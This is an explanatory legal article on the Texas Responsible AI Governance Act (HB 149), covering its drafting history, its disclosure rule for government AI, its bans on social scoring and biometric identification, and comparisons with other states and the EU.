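# Government AI use rules in the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149)

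## What is the Texas act, and which public bodies does it bind?

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149 of 2025, or HB 149, often called TRAIGA) is a state law on the development and use of artificial intelligence. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Three of its rules bind state and local government. Agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. Public bodies may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that can lead to unfair treatment or a breach of their rights. The act also limits how public bodies may use AI to identify a particular person, without that person's consent, from biometric data (such as fingerprints, voiceprints or iris patterns) or from images on the internet.

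Other parts of the act apply beyond government. No one may build or run an AI system to incite suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The act also sets up a programme in which companies can test AI systems without the usual licences, and a seven-member advisory council that cannot issue binding rules. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, must collect from each state agency an evaluation of the AI that agency uses or is considering.

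### How rules for everyone became rules for government

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote the bill. Senator Charles Schwertner, a Republican from Georgetown, sponsored it in the Senate and chairs the committee that heard it, Business and Commerce, according to The Dallas Express. Schwertner's late amendments settled which public bodies the two bans would bind.

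Capriglione's first attempt was House Bill 1709, which he filed in December 2024 and aimed mainly at business. The text in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and bills, centres on "high-risk" systems, which are the main factor in a decision about someone's job, housing, insurance, medical care or the like. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and give their customers a written report on each system's limits. Companies deploying such a system would have had to assess its impact every year. Consumers would have had a right to learn, before or during any interaction, what the system was for and which factors it used.

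The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* traces the model for Capriglione's earlier bill to the European Union's AI Act, while Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* traces it to Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Technology companies called the bill too broad and burdensome, according to the Tribune, and it never reached a House committee. Capriglione filed HB 149 instead in March 2025.

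MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) traces HB 149's government rules to HB 1709, a broader consumer-protection bill. HB 1709 required every developer and deployer of a high-risk system to give consumers a notice, and it banned social scoring and biometric identification for everyone. HB 149 kept all three rules but applied them only to government, and it dropped most of the duties on business. This history helps explain some odd drafting, such as public agencies owing a duty to "consumers". Capriglione did not extend HB 1709's annual impact assessments to government. MultiState noted that the March text of HB 149 still let consumers appeal harmful AI decisions, but the final act has no such right.

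The Texas House passed HB 149 on 23 April 2025 by 146 votes to 3, and the Senate passed an amended version on 23 May by 31 to 0. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the act on 22 June.

Schwertner told his committee that the bill "aims to protect individual rights and privacy" while encouraging the safe advancement of AI, a description that closely follows the statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Texas Scorecard, a Texas news site, reported that he also described the act as an "outcomes-based approach". Capriglione explained this idea more fully, saying that lawmakers had avoided regulating the technical inputs of AI and had concentrated on what systems may and may not do. That describes the two bans fairly well but fits the disclosure rule less well, since an agency has to give notice whatever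 the conversation leads to.

In the same session, Schwertner filed his own AI bill, which covered only private companies. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2966* would have required any company that uses AI to make a decision with a material or legal effect on a consumer to "establish a framework" for protecting consumers. The bill did not specify what the framework had to contain, and it capped the penalty at one dollar. The one-dollar cap suggests that the bill was a placeholder for a fuller text, though nothing in the bill confirms this. LegiPlex's *Texas Senate Bill SB2966* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no committee or floor dates for it.

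### Which public bodies fall under the rules

The scope of the government rules depends on a few definitions. The act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, predictions or recommendations, that can influence physical or virtual environments. HB 1709 concentrated on high-risk uses, but HB 149 has no risk threshold, so the definition covers a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection as well as a face-matching tool. An online form that adds up fees by a fixed formula probably falls outside it, because the form doesn't "infer" how to generate its output.

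A consumer is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one. A homeowner who asks a city chatbot about a permit for a back porch is a consumer, but a building contractor asking the same question for a client, a city employee asking about leave, and a visitor from Oklahoma are not. The disclosure rule requires agencies to give notice to consumers, while the two bans protect people whether or not they are consumers.

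The bans apply to any "governmental entity", a term that the committee version of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149* (2025), did not define. On 23 May, the day of its vote on the bill, the Senate adopted three amendments without objection. One defined the term as any department, commission, board, office, authority or other administrative unit of the state, or of a political subdivision such as a city or county, that exercises governmental functions under state law. The same amendment excluded hospital districts and public institutions of higher education, including university systems.

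The Texas Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) records the wording of the amendment and the result, but gives no reasons for exempting these bodies. One possible reason is that the biometric ban covers developing a system as well as deploying it, which would have given a university laboratory working on iris recognition grounds to worry. But that would not explain why university administrators should be exempt from the ban on social scoring.

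The exclusions may also be narrower than they seem, because they are part of the definition of "governmental entity", a term the disclosure rule does not use. That rule binds a "governmental agency", which the act does not define. Read literally, the act exempts a public university from the two bans but may still require it to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025), a news item from the week of the vote, says the excluded bodies are exempt from all of the bill's requirements. Schwertner may well have intended that, but a court would have to reach that reading despite the two different terms. The act's list of purposes uses a third term when it mentions notice of AI use by "state agencies", which gives a city some basis for arguing that it owes no notice at all.

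A city permit office is an office of a political subdivision and does governmental work, so both bans apply to it. For instance, it may not have an AI system score applicants on their social media posts and then hold up the permits of those who score badly. If it runs a chatbot for homeowners, it must tell them they are interacting with AI, provided that "governmental agency" includes city offices, as the ordinary meaning of the term suggests. A county sheriff's office is in the same position, but the biometric limits matter most there because identifying people is a large part of police work.

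Neither ban applies to state universities. Their campus police are presumably excluded too, as part of the institution, so a campus officer and a city officer may work under different rules for the same identification software. Public hospital districts are also excluded, although their hospitals still appear to owe patients a notice under a separate clause on health care, which binds "the provider" of a treatment. The exclusion depends on a body's legal form rather than its work, so the bans still apply to a hospital that a state department runs directly.

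Nor does the exclusion free a university from the whole act. The rules against unlawful discrimination and against impairing constitutional rights bind any "person", and the disclosure section itself uses that word for an agency, so a public university probably remains subject to them. (Another of Schwertner's amendments adds that the section on constitutional rights creates no new ones.)

Under his remaining amendment, a state agency need not carry out a duty to take action under the act in any year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated funds for it, though the agency may use other money if it has some. An agency that does not act for this reason must certify that in its next budget request and estimate the cost. This clause seems to cover the disclosure rule but not the bans, because refraining from something is not taking an action. Cities and counties are not excused,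 since the clause mentions only state agencies.

It is hard to judge how much this clause matters in practice. *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (McGinty, 2025), the official cost estimate, put the bill's cost at about $24.9 million over two years, all of it for the attorney general and the Department of Information Resources, and listed nothing for notices at other agencies. A one-sentence notice at the top of a chat window costs almost nothing, so it would be odd for an agency to claim it lacked the funds, but the clause seems to allow it.

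### A city's own limits on AI

Under Section 552.003 of the act, the chapter containing the government rules "supersedes and preempts any ordinance, resolution, rule, or other regulation" of a political subdivision regarding the use of AI systems. The Dallas Express described the aim as keeping localities from setting different standards. The obvious case is a city that tries to regulate companies' use of AI.

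Suppose a city council passes an ordinance banning its own police from using face recognition, or a resolution requiring a public hearing for every purchase of an AI system. Read literally, the act's preemption section overrides both measures, because they regard the use of AI systems and the section has no exception for rules a city makes for itself. The section applies even if a local rule doesn't conflict with the act. The state's rules therefore set both the minimum and the maximum that local law can require of a city department.

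The section can arguably be read more narrowly. The phrase "or other regulation" suggests rules by which a city governs other people, and a city manager's instruction to staff is hardly regulation in that sense. A city also doesn't need an ordinance to decline a purchase. HB 149 doesn't require it to use AI, and it can turn down a contract or write conditions into one. The legislature also passed a separate law in 2025, SB 1964, on how state agencies and local governments manage their AI systems, which would be strange if cities could make no internal rules about AI. So a police chief can probably keep declining to use face recognition. A council that wants to bind the next chief is in a weaker position, because it would usually do so by ordinance, and ordinances come first on the section's list.

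### The threat of a federal moratorium

Federal law could have blocked enforcement of the Texas act. In June 2025 Congress was considering a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, and states that ignored it stood to lose substantial federal funds. In a message that accompanies the Texas Legislature's signed copy (2025), Governor Abbott wrote that he was signing the act because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If federal law did prohibit state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding. The US Senate then removed the moratorium from the bill, Texas Scorecard reported.

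As Abbott described it, the moratorium covered "AI-related laws or regulations" without distinguishing laws for companies from laws for government, so on its face it would have reached the rules a state makes for its own agencies. But it prohibited enforcement, and an agency that puts a notice on its chatbot is not enforcing anything against anyone. A governor can also tell executive agencies to avoid social scoring with or without a statute. The part of the government rules most vulnerable to the moratorium would have been the attorney general's power to act against a public body that broke them.

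An agency instructed to protect federal money could have decided it was safest to set aside all the Texas rules, including those it could lawfully have followed voluntarily. Abbott's warning also extended beyond the 2025 budget bill to whatever federal law might "ultimately" prohibit.

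## When must a Texas agency disclose its AI, and what do other states require?

The disclosure rule is section 552.051 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code. Under the current chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a governmental agency that makes available an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" must tell each consumer that they are interacting with AI. The rest of the section covers when and how the agency does this, and health care.

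### What sets off the duty, and what the notice must contain

An agency can make a system available without building or owning it, so a chatbot that a vendor runs on the agency's website probably counts. The word "intended" excludes tools that consumers come across only by accident. Most of the hard cases depend on the meaning of "interact", which the section doesn't define. A chatbot interacts with people on any reading, but a search box that uses AI to rank pages on a city website is less clear. A resident types something in and the system responds, yet few people would describe that as interacting with an AI system.

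Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, seems to overstate how widely the duty will apply. It predicts that the duty will soon cover almost every contact between an agency and a consumer, because the act defines AI broadly and AI's uses are multiplying. But the firm's own examples of AI systems include grammar checkers and business automation, which agency staff can use without any member of the public interacting with them.

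The agency must give the notice before or at the time of the interaction. If a human clerk hands a conversation over to an AI system, the agency presumably owes the notice at the handover. The notice need only state that the consumer is interacting with AI. The agency doesn't have to explain what the system does or offer a human instead, and Norton Rose Fulbright points out that it doesn't need the consumer's consent. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the bill as Capriglione filed it, gives this one required fact as item (1) of a list with no item (2). The list looks like the remnant of a longer one, and HB 1709 had required more.

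The disclosure duty applies even when a reasonable consumer would obviously know they are dealing with AI. This avoids arguments about what a reasonable consumer would notice, but it also requires some pointless notices. Calling a chatbot "AI Assistant" does not excuse the agency from the duty, though a prominent enough label might itself count as disclosure.

The notice must be clear and conspicuous and "written in plain language". Norton Rose Fulbright paraphrases this as plain English, but the section doesn't specify a language, and an English notice would be of little help to someone using a chatbot in Spanish. The section also doesn't address how the "written" requirement applies to phone calls, though an agency whose AI system answers calls can presumably comply by having it read a written script aloud.

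The notice may not use a dark pattern. The act takes this term from the state's consumer privacy law, which defines it as an interface designed or manipulated with the effect of substantially impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Norton Rose Fulbright reads this to mean that an agency may not coax people into continuing after the notice when they might have preferred to stop, or hide the fact that an AI conversation is about to begin.

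The section also lets an agency give the notice through a hyperlink to a separate web page. This is in tension with the requirement that the notice be conspicuous, because people who don't click the link won't see the page. The sensible reading is that a hyperlink is one permitted method and must still meet the other requirements. A link labelled "You are talking to AI: read more" would easily meet them because the label itself discloses the AI, but a link to the same page labelled "Terms of use" probably would not.

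### Two AI systems at a city water department

Suppose a city's water department puts a chatbot on its billing page, and a resident asks it why her home water bill has doubled. The city makes the chatbot available and intends customers to use it, so it owes her the notice. One sentence above the text box would be enough: "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person." If a restaurant owner asks about the restaurant's bill, the city owes no notice under this section because the owner is acting in a commercial context. But the city can't tell the two apart before they start typing, so in practice it will show the notice to everyone. *LLMs in Municipal Practice* (McKamie, 2026), a guide for Texas city attorneys, also applies the duty to chatbots on city websites and permitting portals.

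Suppose the city also uses AI to score applications for aid from households that can't pay their bills. A resident fills in a form, the system ranks it, and a clerk sends her a letter with the result. The score may matter far more to her than anything the chatbot tells her, but section 552.051 appears to require no notice because the scoring system isn't intended to interact with her.

The resident may still get a notice under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, a separate law on how public bodies manage AI. It requires state agencies and local governments to put a standardized notice on related applications and websites if an AI system is public-facing or is a "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. A factor is controlling if it is the main basis for the decision or could alter the outcome. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect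 on someone's access to a government service. Help with a water bill probably qualifies. The Department of Information Resources writes the form, which must give general information about the system, its data sources, and the agency's privacy and ethics measures. The resident would learn from it that the city uses such a system, but not how the system scored her.

### Does "governmental agency" include a city?

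The disclosure rule uses the undefined term "governmental agency", while the two bans use the defined term "governmental entity". This mismatch seems to come from the order of drafting. Capriglione's bill used "government agency" in the disclosure rule, and the committee version used "governmental agency", according to the Texas Senate Research Center's summary. A later Senate amendment added a definition of "governmental entity" but did not change the disclosure rule.

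Few lawyers remark on the difference between "agency" and "entity". Pozza, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, use "agencies" for the notice duty and "entities" for social scoring without comment. Norton Rose Fulbright says hospital districts and universities are exempt from the notice duty, but the provisions it cites define "deployer" and "developer". The exclusions are actually in the definition of "governmental entity". *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare*, from the law firm Hendershot Cowart, says the duty applies to "state governmental agencies", which would leave out a city water department.

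City attorneys read the disclosure duty as applying to cities. McKamie writes that the act imposes obligations directly on local governments that deploy AI. *AI & IT for JDs*, a set of slides by Alani and Mueller, two attorneys for the city of Dripping Springs, puts the disclosure duty first in its summary of the act for other municipal lawyers. They are probably right, and because the notice is only one sentence long, a city has little reason to dispute the duty in court. Drafters can easily avoid the doubt by naming local governments in the text. A California bill on companion chatbots for children, AB 1064, expressly named any "state or local government agency", according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), though the governor vetoed it.

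### The health care clause

When an AI system is used "in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must give the patient "the disclosure under Subsection (b)" by the date treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This duty appears to cover private providers as well as public ones. The final text puts it on "the provider" without limiting it to public ones, and it defines health care services by the licence of the person providing them, which private doctors also hold. However, Subsection (b) is the rule for agencies, so the clause could also be read as only adjusting the timing for public hospitals and clinics. The bill's history gives this narrower reading some support, because the version Capriglione filed mentioned health care only to allow notice through the forms patients sign on arrival.

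Most law firms take the broader view. Norton Rose Fulbright and Hendershot Cowart both state that the clause covers private providers. Gollwitzer's *Texas 89th Legislature* (2025), Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* and Epstein Becker Green's *Lone Star AI* apply it to providers generally. Holland & Knight (2025) says the clause is meant to let patients make informed choices, including whether to go to a different provider. Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" but expects Texas authorities to enforce it against organizations that use AI in care. Pozza and colleagues treat notice as a government duty and do not discuss the health care clause, which is more an omission than a contrary opinion.

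It is less clear which AI counts. The clause borrows a disclosure that someone is *interacting* with AI, and a patient doesn't interact with software that checks an X-ray in a back room. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* applies the duty to treatment in which the patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system". The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Update* applies it more broadly, to any AI system used in a health care service. Norton Rose Fulbright also includes imaging tools that patients never see. Spencer Fane's *Texas Enacts Comprehensive AI Governance Law* raises the case of a provider who doesn't know that another company's diagnostic tool contains AI, which the clause doesn't address.

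The dispute matters less for diagnosis because a separate 2025 law, SB 1188, already requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it to their patients, as Gollwitzer notes. Norton Rose Fulbright warns, however, that a form saying AI "may" be used might not be enough, because the clause applies where AI "is" used. SB 1964 lets public hospitals put that kind of general statement in their consent forms, but only to satisfy that law's own standardized notice requirement.

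### The second rule for state agencies

SB 1964 also added a separate disclosure rule, section 2054.707 of the Government Code. A state agency that uses a public-facing AI system must clearly tell people that they are interacting with AI, as a state code of ethics prescribes, unless a reasonable person would already know. FindLaw's *Texas Government Code § 2054.707. Disclosure Requirements* (2026) gives this text as current on 1 January 2026, the day HB 149 took effect.

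SB 1964 excuses a state agency from announcing an obvious chatbot, while HB 149 requires the announcement. An agency can comply with both laws on this point by announcing every chatbot, because the exception in SB 1964 doesn't forbid the notice.

HB 149 is stricter in some respects, but SB 1964 covers more people. It protects "the public" and not just consumers, so it also covers a contractor asking about a client's permit and a visitor from another state. The safe course for a state agency is to show everyone a plain notice every time, in whatever form the code of ethics requires.

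To rely on the exception, an agency would have to argue that SB 1964 overrides HB 149. The usual rule that the later of two conflicting statutes prevails would not help, because both bills had their final vote on 30 May 2025. A city can't argue that SB 1964 overrides HB 149, because section 2054.707 binds only state agencies.

### Can a state agency skip the notice for lack of money?

Section 9 of HB 149 excuses state agencies from unfunded duties to act. It applies to the disclosure rule because "shall disclose" creates a duty to act. It doesn't apply to the two bans, which use "may not", or to local governments.

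A Texas agency that relies on the clause must certify this in its next budget request to the Legislative Budget Board, which oversees state budgeting. Texas budgets for two years at a time and the present period ends in August 2027, so any use of the clause should first appear in certificates included in the requests for fiscal years 2028 and 2029.

If the state budget set aside no money for notices, as the official cost estimate suggests, agencies can invoke the clause, but they would gain very little. Section 9 covers only the duties in HB 149, and SB 1964 has no similar clause. An agency that skipped the HB 149 notice would still have to notify the public under section 2054.707 whenever its AI was not obvious, so it could omit the notice only for chatbots that everyone already recognizes as AI.

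### Who owes notice in other states

Utah's disclosure rules focus on businesses. Its AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024, and the legislature narrowed it in 2025. According to Reed Smith, a company that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must now disclose it if the customer clearly and unambiguously asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions that involve sensitive personal information, such as medical advice that a patient might act on. A company that discloses its AI at the outset and throughout the conversation gains legal protection. A Utah customer who doesn't ask may therefore never learn that a company is using AI, whereas a Texas agency must disclose it without being asked.

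A separate Utah law on mental health chatbots requires a notice before first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The Texas act sets no such schedule, but its phrase "before or at the time of interaction" suggests that each conversation needs a notice. A permanent line above the text box would satisfy this.

Maine's 2025 chatbot law also concerns trade. It requires notice only where a chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human. Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, as passed, required disclosure from companies offering AI systems intended to interact with consumers, except where the AI would be obvious to a reasonable person. The phrase "intended to interact with consumers" is almost the same as the one in the Texas act. Colorado's legislature postponed its act in 2025 and continued to debate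 its contents, so the 2024 wording is better evidence of the Texas phrase's origin than of what Colorado requires of companies today.

California and Kentucky, like Texas, put the duty to disclose AI use on government. California's SB 896 of 2024 applies to state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits. It covers letters, emails and chats, and the disclosure must stay visible throughout a chat. The agency must also explain how to reach a human employee, which would be more useful to a resident with a doubled water bill than knowing she is talking to a machine.

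Kentucky's SB 4 of 2025 goes further than Texas law on AI systems that the public doesn't see. It requires state bodies to disclose when they use AI to make or inform a decision about a person or business. A Kentucky state agency that used AI to score applications for help with bills would have to make that public under the state's main disclosure rule, while an applicant in Texas would depend on the standardized notice in SB 1964.

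### A bill to extend the Texas rule to business

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The Texas legislature had no regular session that year. For the 2027 session, Representative Suleman Lalani, a Democrat from Sugar Land, has filed House Bill 914, which would extend the disclosure rule from government agencies to businesses and other private entities. They would have to disclose their AI before or when an interaction begins, starting on 1 September 2027, according to 600 ESPN El Paso's *New Texas Bill Targets AI Customer Service Conversations*.

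HB 914 would revive a notice requirement from HB 1709 that Capriglione gave up, and would extend it beyond the high-risk systems that HB 1709 covered. If HB 914 leaves the rest of section 552.051 as it is, companies would have to disclose even an obvious chatbot, which neither Maine's law nor Colorado's 2024 text requires. Private clinics would also have to give notice of any AI system meant to talk to patients, however a court reads the health care clause.

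## What do the social scoring and biometric bans forbid, in Texas and elsewhere?

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) contains two bans, section 552.053 on social scoring and section 552.054 on biometric identification. They may rule out an AI system even if the agency gives the disclosure notice required by section 552.051.

### The elements of the social scoring ban

Four things must be true before an agency breaks the social scoring ban. A governmental entity must use or deploy an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The entity must intend to assign "a social score or similar categorical estimation or valuation". And the score must lead, or be capable of leading, to one of three results:

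1. bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the behaviour or characteristics were "observed or noted";
2. bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour or characteristics;
3. infringement of a right under the US or Texas constitution, or under state or federal law.

The ban covers both known characteristics and those a system infers or predicts. It protects groups as well as individuals, so rating a whole neighbourhood can violate it. The ban doesn't mention developing a system, so a city could apparently build a scoring system and test it on invented residents.

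The intent must be the agency's, since software has none, and it is an intent to score people, not to harm them. An agency that buys a tool to score people has that intent, however good its motives. What counts as a "social score" is less clear, because the act doesn't define the term. An agency could argue that a score with one narrow purpose, such as predicting who will miss an appointment, isn't social. The words "similar categorical estimation or valuation" weaken that argument but don't settle the question.

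### A civic trust score and a fraud-risk score

Suppose a city buys an AI system that reads residents' social media posts, gives each resident a "civic trust" score, and sends low scorers to the back of the queue for building permits. The posts are social behaviour, and the city bought the system to produce the score. The treatment is in an unrelated context because a resident's jokes about the mayor have no bearing on whether a building is safe. Marking people down for criticising officials would probably also infringe their right to free speech. The ban would still apply if a clerk made the final decision, because it covers scores that may lead to the bad treatment.

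The city could argue that the two contexts are the same because its permit office "noted" the posts while reviewing an application. A court would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of the ban. The bill text filed in the Texas Legislature in March 2025 left less room for the argument because it referred to the context in which the data was "originally generated or collected".

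If the system scored applicants only on their past building-code violations, the city would be much less likely to violate the social scoring ban. Those violations are relevant to the permit, and a slower review is a proportionate response to repeat violations.

A benefits agency's fraud-risk score is a closer case. Suppose its AI system compares claims for food aid with wage records and past overpayments, and the agency sends an investigator to the households with the highest scores. The agency could argue that it is rating claims, not people, or that a fraud estimate isn't a social score. Even if it lost both arguments, it could probably keep the system, because it is using data about income to check income and an investigator's visit is a modest burden.

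Other data or harsher consequences could make the same system unlawful. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which interprets a different law, treats a welfare agency's fraud score as prohibited if it relies on things with no apparent link to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms. It allows a score built from relevant, lawfully collected data. Another of its examples of a prohibited system, modelled on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is a tax authority's profiling of families by low income and dual nationality, which leads the authority to stop their payments and demand money back.

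A Texas agency that stopped welfare payments based on a score alone would also risk infringing a legal right. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the government ends their benefits.

It isn't clear that any Texas agency was doing social scoring before the ban. The House committee's bill analysis justifies the bill by citing AI systems that may compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistaken decisions, but it names no agency that had scored residents. The ban looks preventive, and much of its wording comes from Europe.

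### What Texas took from the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act also bans social scoring.

| Element | Texas, section 552.053 | EU, Article 5(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | State and local governmental entities | Public bodies and private companies |
| Acts covered | Using or deploying | Placing on the market, putting into service or using |
| Basis of the score | Social behaviour or personal characteristics | The same, plus "personality" characteristics, over a certain period of time |
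| Intent | To assign a social score or similar valuation | No separate requirement |
| Unrelated context | Compared with where the behaviour was observed or noted | Compared with where the data was originally generated or collected |
| Disproportionate treatment | Sufficient result | Sufficient result |
| Infringement of a legal right | Sufficient result | Not a separate result |

The bill as Capriglione filed it followed the European clause almost word for word, including the phrase about a period of time. But it applied only when a system produced all of the listed results, while the EU requires only one, and it covered only government systems used "to constrain civil liberties". A city could have defended its trust score by showing that the score did not constrain anyone's civil liberties, even if the posts had nothing to do with the permit.

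The intent requirement comes from Capriglione's 2024 draft. As AGORA reproduces it, the draft banned developing or deploying AI to rate people "with the intent to determine a social score", and it didn't require a harmful result. The House committee combined the two approaches in a version that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) dates to 10 April 2025. It restored the intent requirement, made any one of the three results sufficient, and removed the restriction to civil liberties. The committee's list of changes includes the intent requirement but omits the switch from all three results to any one, which probably mattered more.

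The wording of section 552.053 didn't change after that, but the definition of an AI system did. The text the Texas House passed still defined it as machine learning that uses data to train statistical models. The Senate committee version substituted the present definition, which doesn't mention training, so it may have extended both bans to systems not trained on data.

The Texas ban is narrower than the European one because it requires intent. If caseworkers use a general AI assistant to summarise files, and it starts labelling some applicants unreliable, the agency may not have intended to score anyone. The Texas ban is broader on timing. The European Commission reads the phrase "over a certain period of time" in the EU ban as suggesting that a one-off rating from one specific context isn't enough, but in Texas a single scan of someone's posts can be enough.

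The third Texas result overlaps with existing law, which forbids agencies from infringing people's rights with or without AI. But it lets the attorney general act on a score that *may* infringe a right, before it has done so. It could also cover a score that uses relevant data and leads to a proportionate penalty but denies someone a hearing.

Neither Texas nor European courts have to follow the European Commission's guidelines, which *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes as non-binding. The European ban remains in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the EU's July 2026 amendments, reports that they added two prohibited practices and rolled back nothing already in force.

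The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act banned social scoring only when it was done by or for public authorities, and the final act extended the ban to companies. Texas instead narrowed its ban to cover only government.

### How far does the biometric ban go?

Under section 552.054, a governmental entity may not develop or deploy an AI system to identify a specific individual without their consent using biometric data or images and other media gathered from the internet or another public source. The provision ends with a condition, "if the gathering would infringe on any right" that the person has under either constitution, federal or Texan, or under other federal or state law. A camera that only counts people in a crowd is outside the ban because it doesn't identify anyone.

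The act's definition of biometric data includes fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris patterns, and other unique biological patterns used to identify someone. It excludes photographs, video and audio recordings, "data generated from" any of these, and information covered by the federal health privacy law. Face recognition software usually measures a face in a photograph or video frame, so those measurements aren't biometric data under the act. The definition lists voiceprints by name but then seems to exclude any voiceprint that software makes from a recording.

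The condition about rights can be read in two ways. It may limit only the part of the ban that covers gathering images and other media. The sentence uses "gathering" only for those, so "the gathering" would naturally refer back to them. The drafting history gives this reading some support, since the filed bill said "if *it* would infringe" and the House committee changed "it" to "the gathering". Under this reading, the act prohibits any AI identification from fingerprints or irises without consent, even if the agency obtained them lawfully.

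The condition may instead limit the whole ban. A comma before "if" often signals that a closing condition applies to everything before it, and an agency can gather fingerprints as well as images. Section 552.054 also has no exception for police, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers meant to require a burglar's consent before a detective could match his fingerprints, as the ban would if the condition limited only part of it.

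For that reason, a court would probably apply the condition to the whole ban. The ban would then forbid identification only where the gathering it relies on already infringes someone's legal rights. It would give the attorney general a new way to enforce those rights but would protect very little that the law didn't already protect.

### Three police searches

**Fingerprints.** A sheriff's office uses AI to match a print from a burglary against prints taken when people were arrested. Fingerprints are biometric data, and the suspect hasn't consented. If the condition covers the whole ban, the search is lawful as long as the office obtained the prints lawfully, and courts have long accepted routine fingerprinting on arrest. If the condition covers only images, the search appears to be illegal, and the office would have to argue that its software isn't an AI system or that a print photographed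 at the scene is "data generated from" a photograph.

If a city detective compares a still from a shop's security camera with the state's driver's licence photographs, the search seems to fall outside the ban on either reading. The face measurements come from photographs, so they aren't biometric data, and neither the shop's camera nor a restricted licence database is a publicly available source. It is less clear that live face recognition falls outside the ban. If a camera measures faces as people walk past and never records the video, it is harder for the agency to argue that the data comes from a recording.

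The second part of the ban seems aimed at searches like those a police department runs through a service such as Clearview AI, whose database consists of face images copied from the internet. The company gathered the images, but the section doesn't require the agency to gather them itself. The people pictured haven't consented to the search, though the department might argue that posting a picture in public amounts to consent. The filed bill would have blocked that argument by providing that the mere existence of an image online was not consent. The House committee removed that provision from the government ban and put a version of it in the state's law on commercial biometrics.

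The department's better defence is that gathering the images infringed nobody's rights. People generally have a weak constitutional claim to privacy in pictures that anyone can see online, so the attorney general would probably need to show that the copying broke a statute. The EU doesn't require a separate violation, because Article 5(1)(e) of its AI Act bans AI systems that build face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras.

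### What section 503.001 adds

Section 503.001, Texas's biometrics law, prohibits capturing someone's biometric identifier for a commercial purpose without first informing them and getting their consent. Its list of identifiers includes a "record of hand or face geometry", and the law doesn't exclude data from photographs. The final text of HB 149 adds that an image's presence online doesn't count as consent unless the person in it made it public.

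A company that copied other people's pictures of someone and measured that person's face for profit might therefore have infringed a right under state law, which would meet the condition in the government ban. But the Senate committee ruled out most such cases by exempting from section 503.001 any AI system developed or deployed to investigate or prosecute illegal activity, or to prevent fraud and security incidents. A face search service built for police seems to fit the exemption. The House-passed bill had no such exemption.

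Under section 552.054, a violation of section 503.001 is also a violation of the biometric ban. This adds little for a police department, which doesn't usually act for a commercial purpose, but it could matter to a city that runs a convention centre and scans ticket holders' faces at the door. Texas's general rules for reading statutes normally count government bodies as "persons", so the city might need the visitors' consent. The clause isn't limited to public bodies, so a company that breaks section 503.001 appears to break HB 149 too, although the rest of section 552.054 applies only to government.

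### How commentators described the bans

Short accounts of the bill made the biometric ban sound stronger than it is. The Texas Tribune described a ban on capturing biometric identifiers without consent, including "facial scanning", but didn't mention the exclusion for photographs or the condition about rights. The Texas Civil Justice League's summary, *AI regulatory legislation clears House committee*, also left out the condition. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* described the filed bill as banning "biometric surveillance without explicit consent", although that version covered only systems designed to constrain civil liberties.

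These omissions matter most for police face recognition. Supporters told the Tribune that the bill was a necessary first step against harms such as racial profiling, but the ban doesn't seem to cover a detective's search of licence photographs. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, praised the bill for focusing on "real harms". His criticism in the Tribune was that individuals can't sue, and it didn't concern face recognition.

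### New Hampshire, Montana and Washington

New Hampshire's HB 1688 of 2024, as enacted, bars state agencies from using AI to classify people by behaviour, socio-economic status or personal characteristics where this results in unlawful discrimination. Montana's HB 178 of 2025 has a similar ban that also covers local government. Neither law requires an intent to assign a social score, so an agency couldn't avoid the bans by calling its score a fraud estimate. But if an agency lowered people's civic trust scores for joking about the mayor, and not for their race or religion, that might not count as unlawful discrimination, so Texas has the stronger rule for that case.

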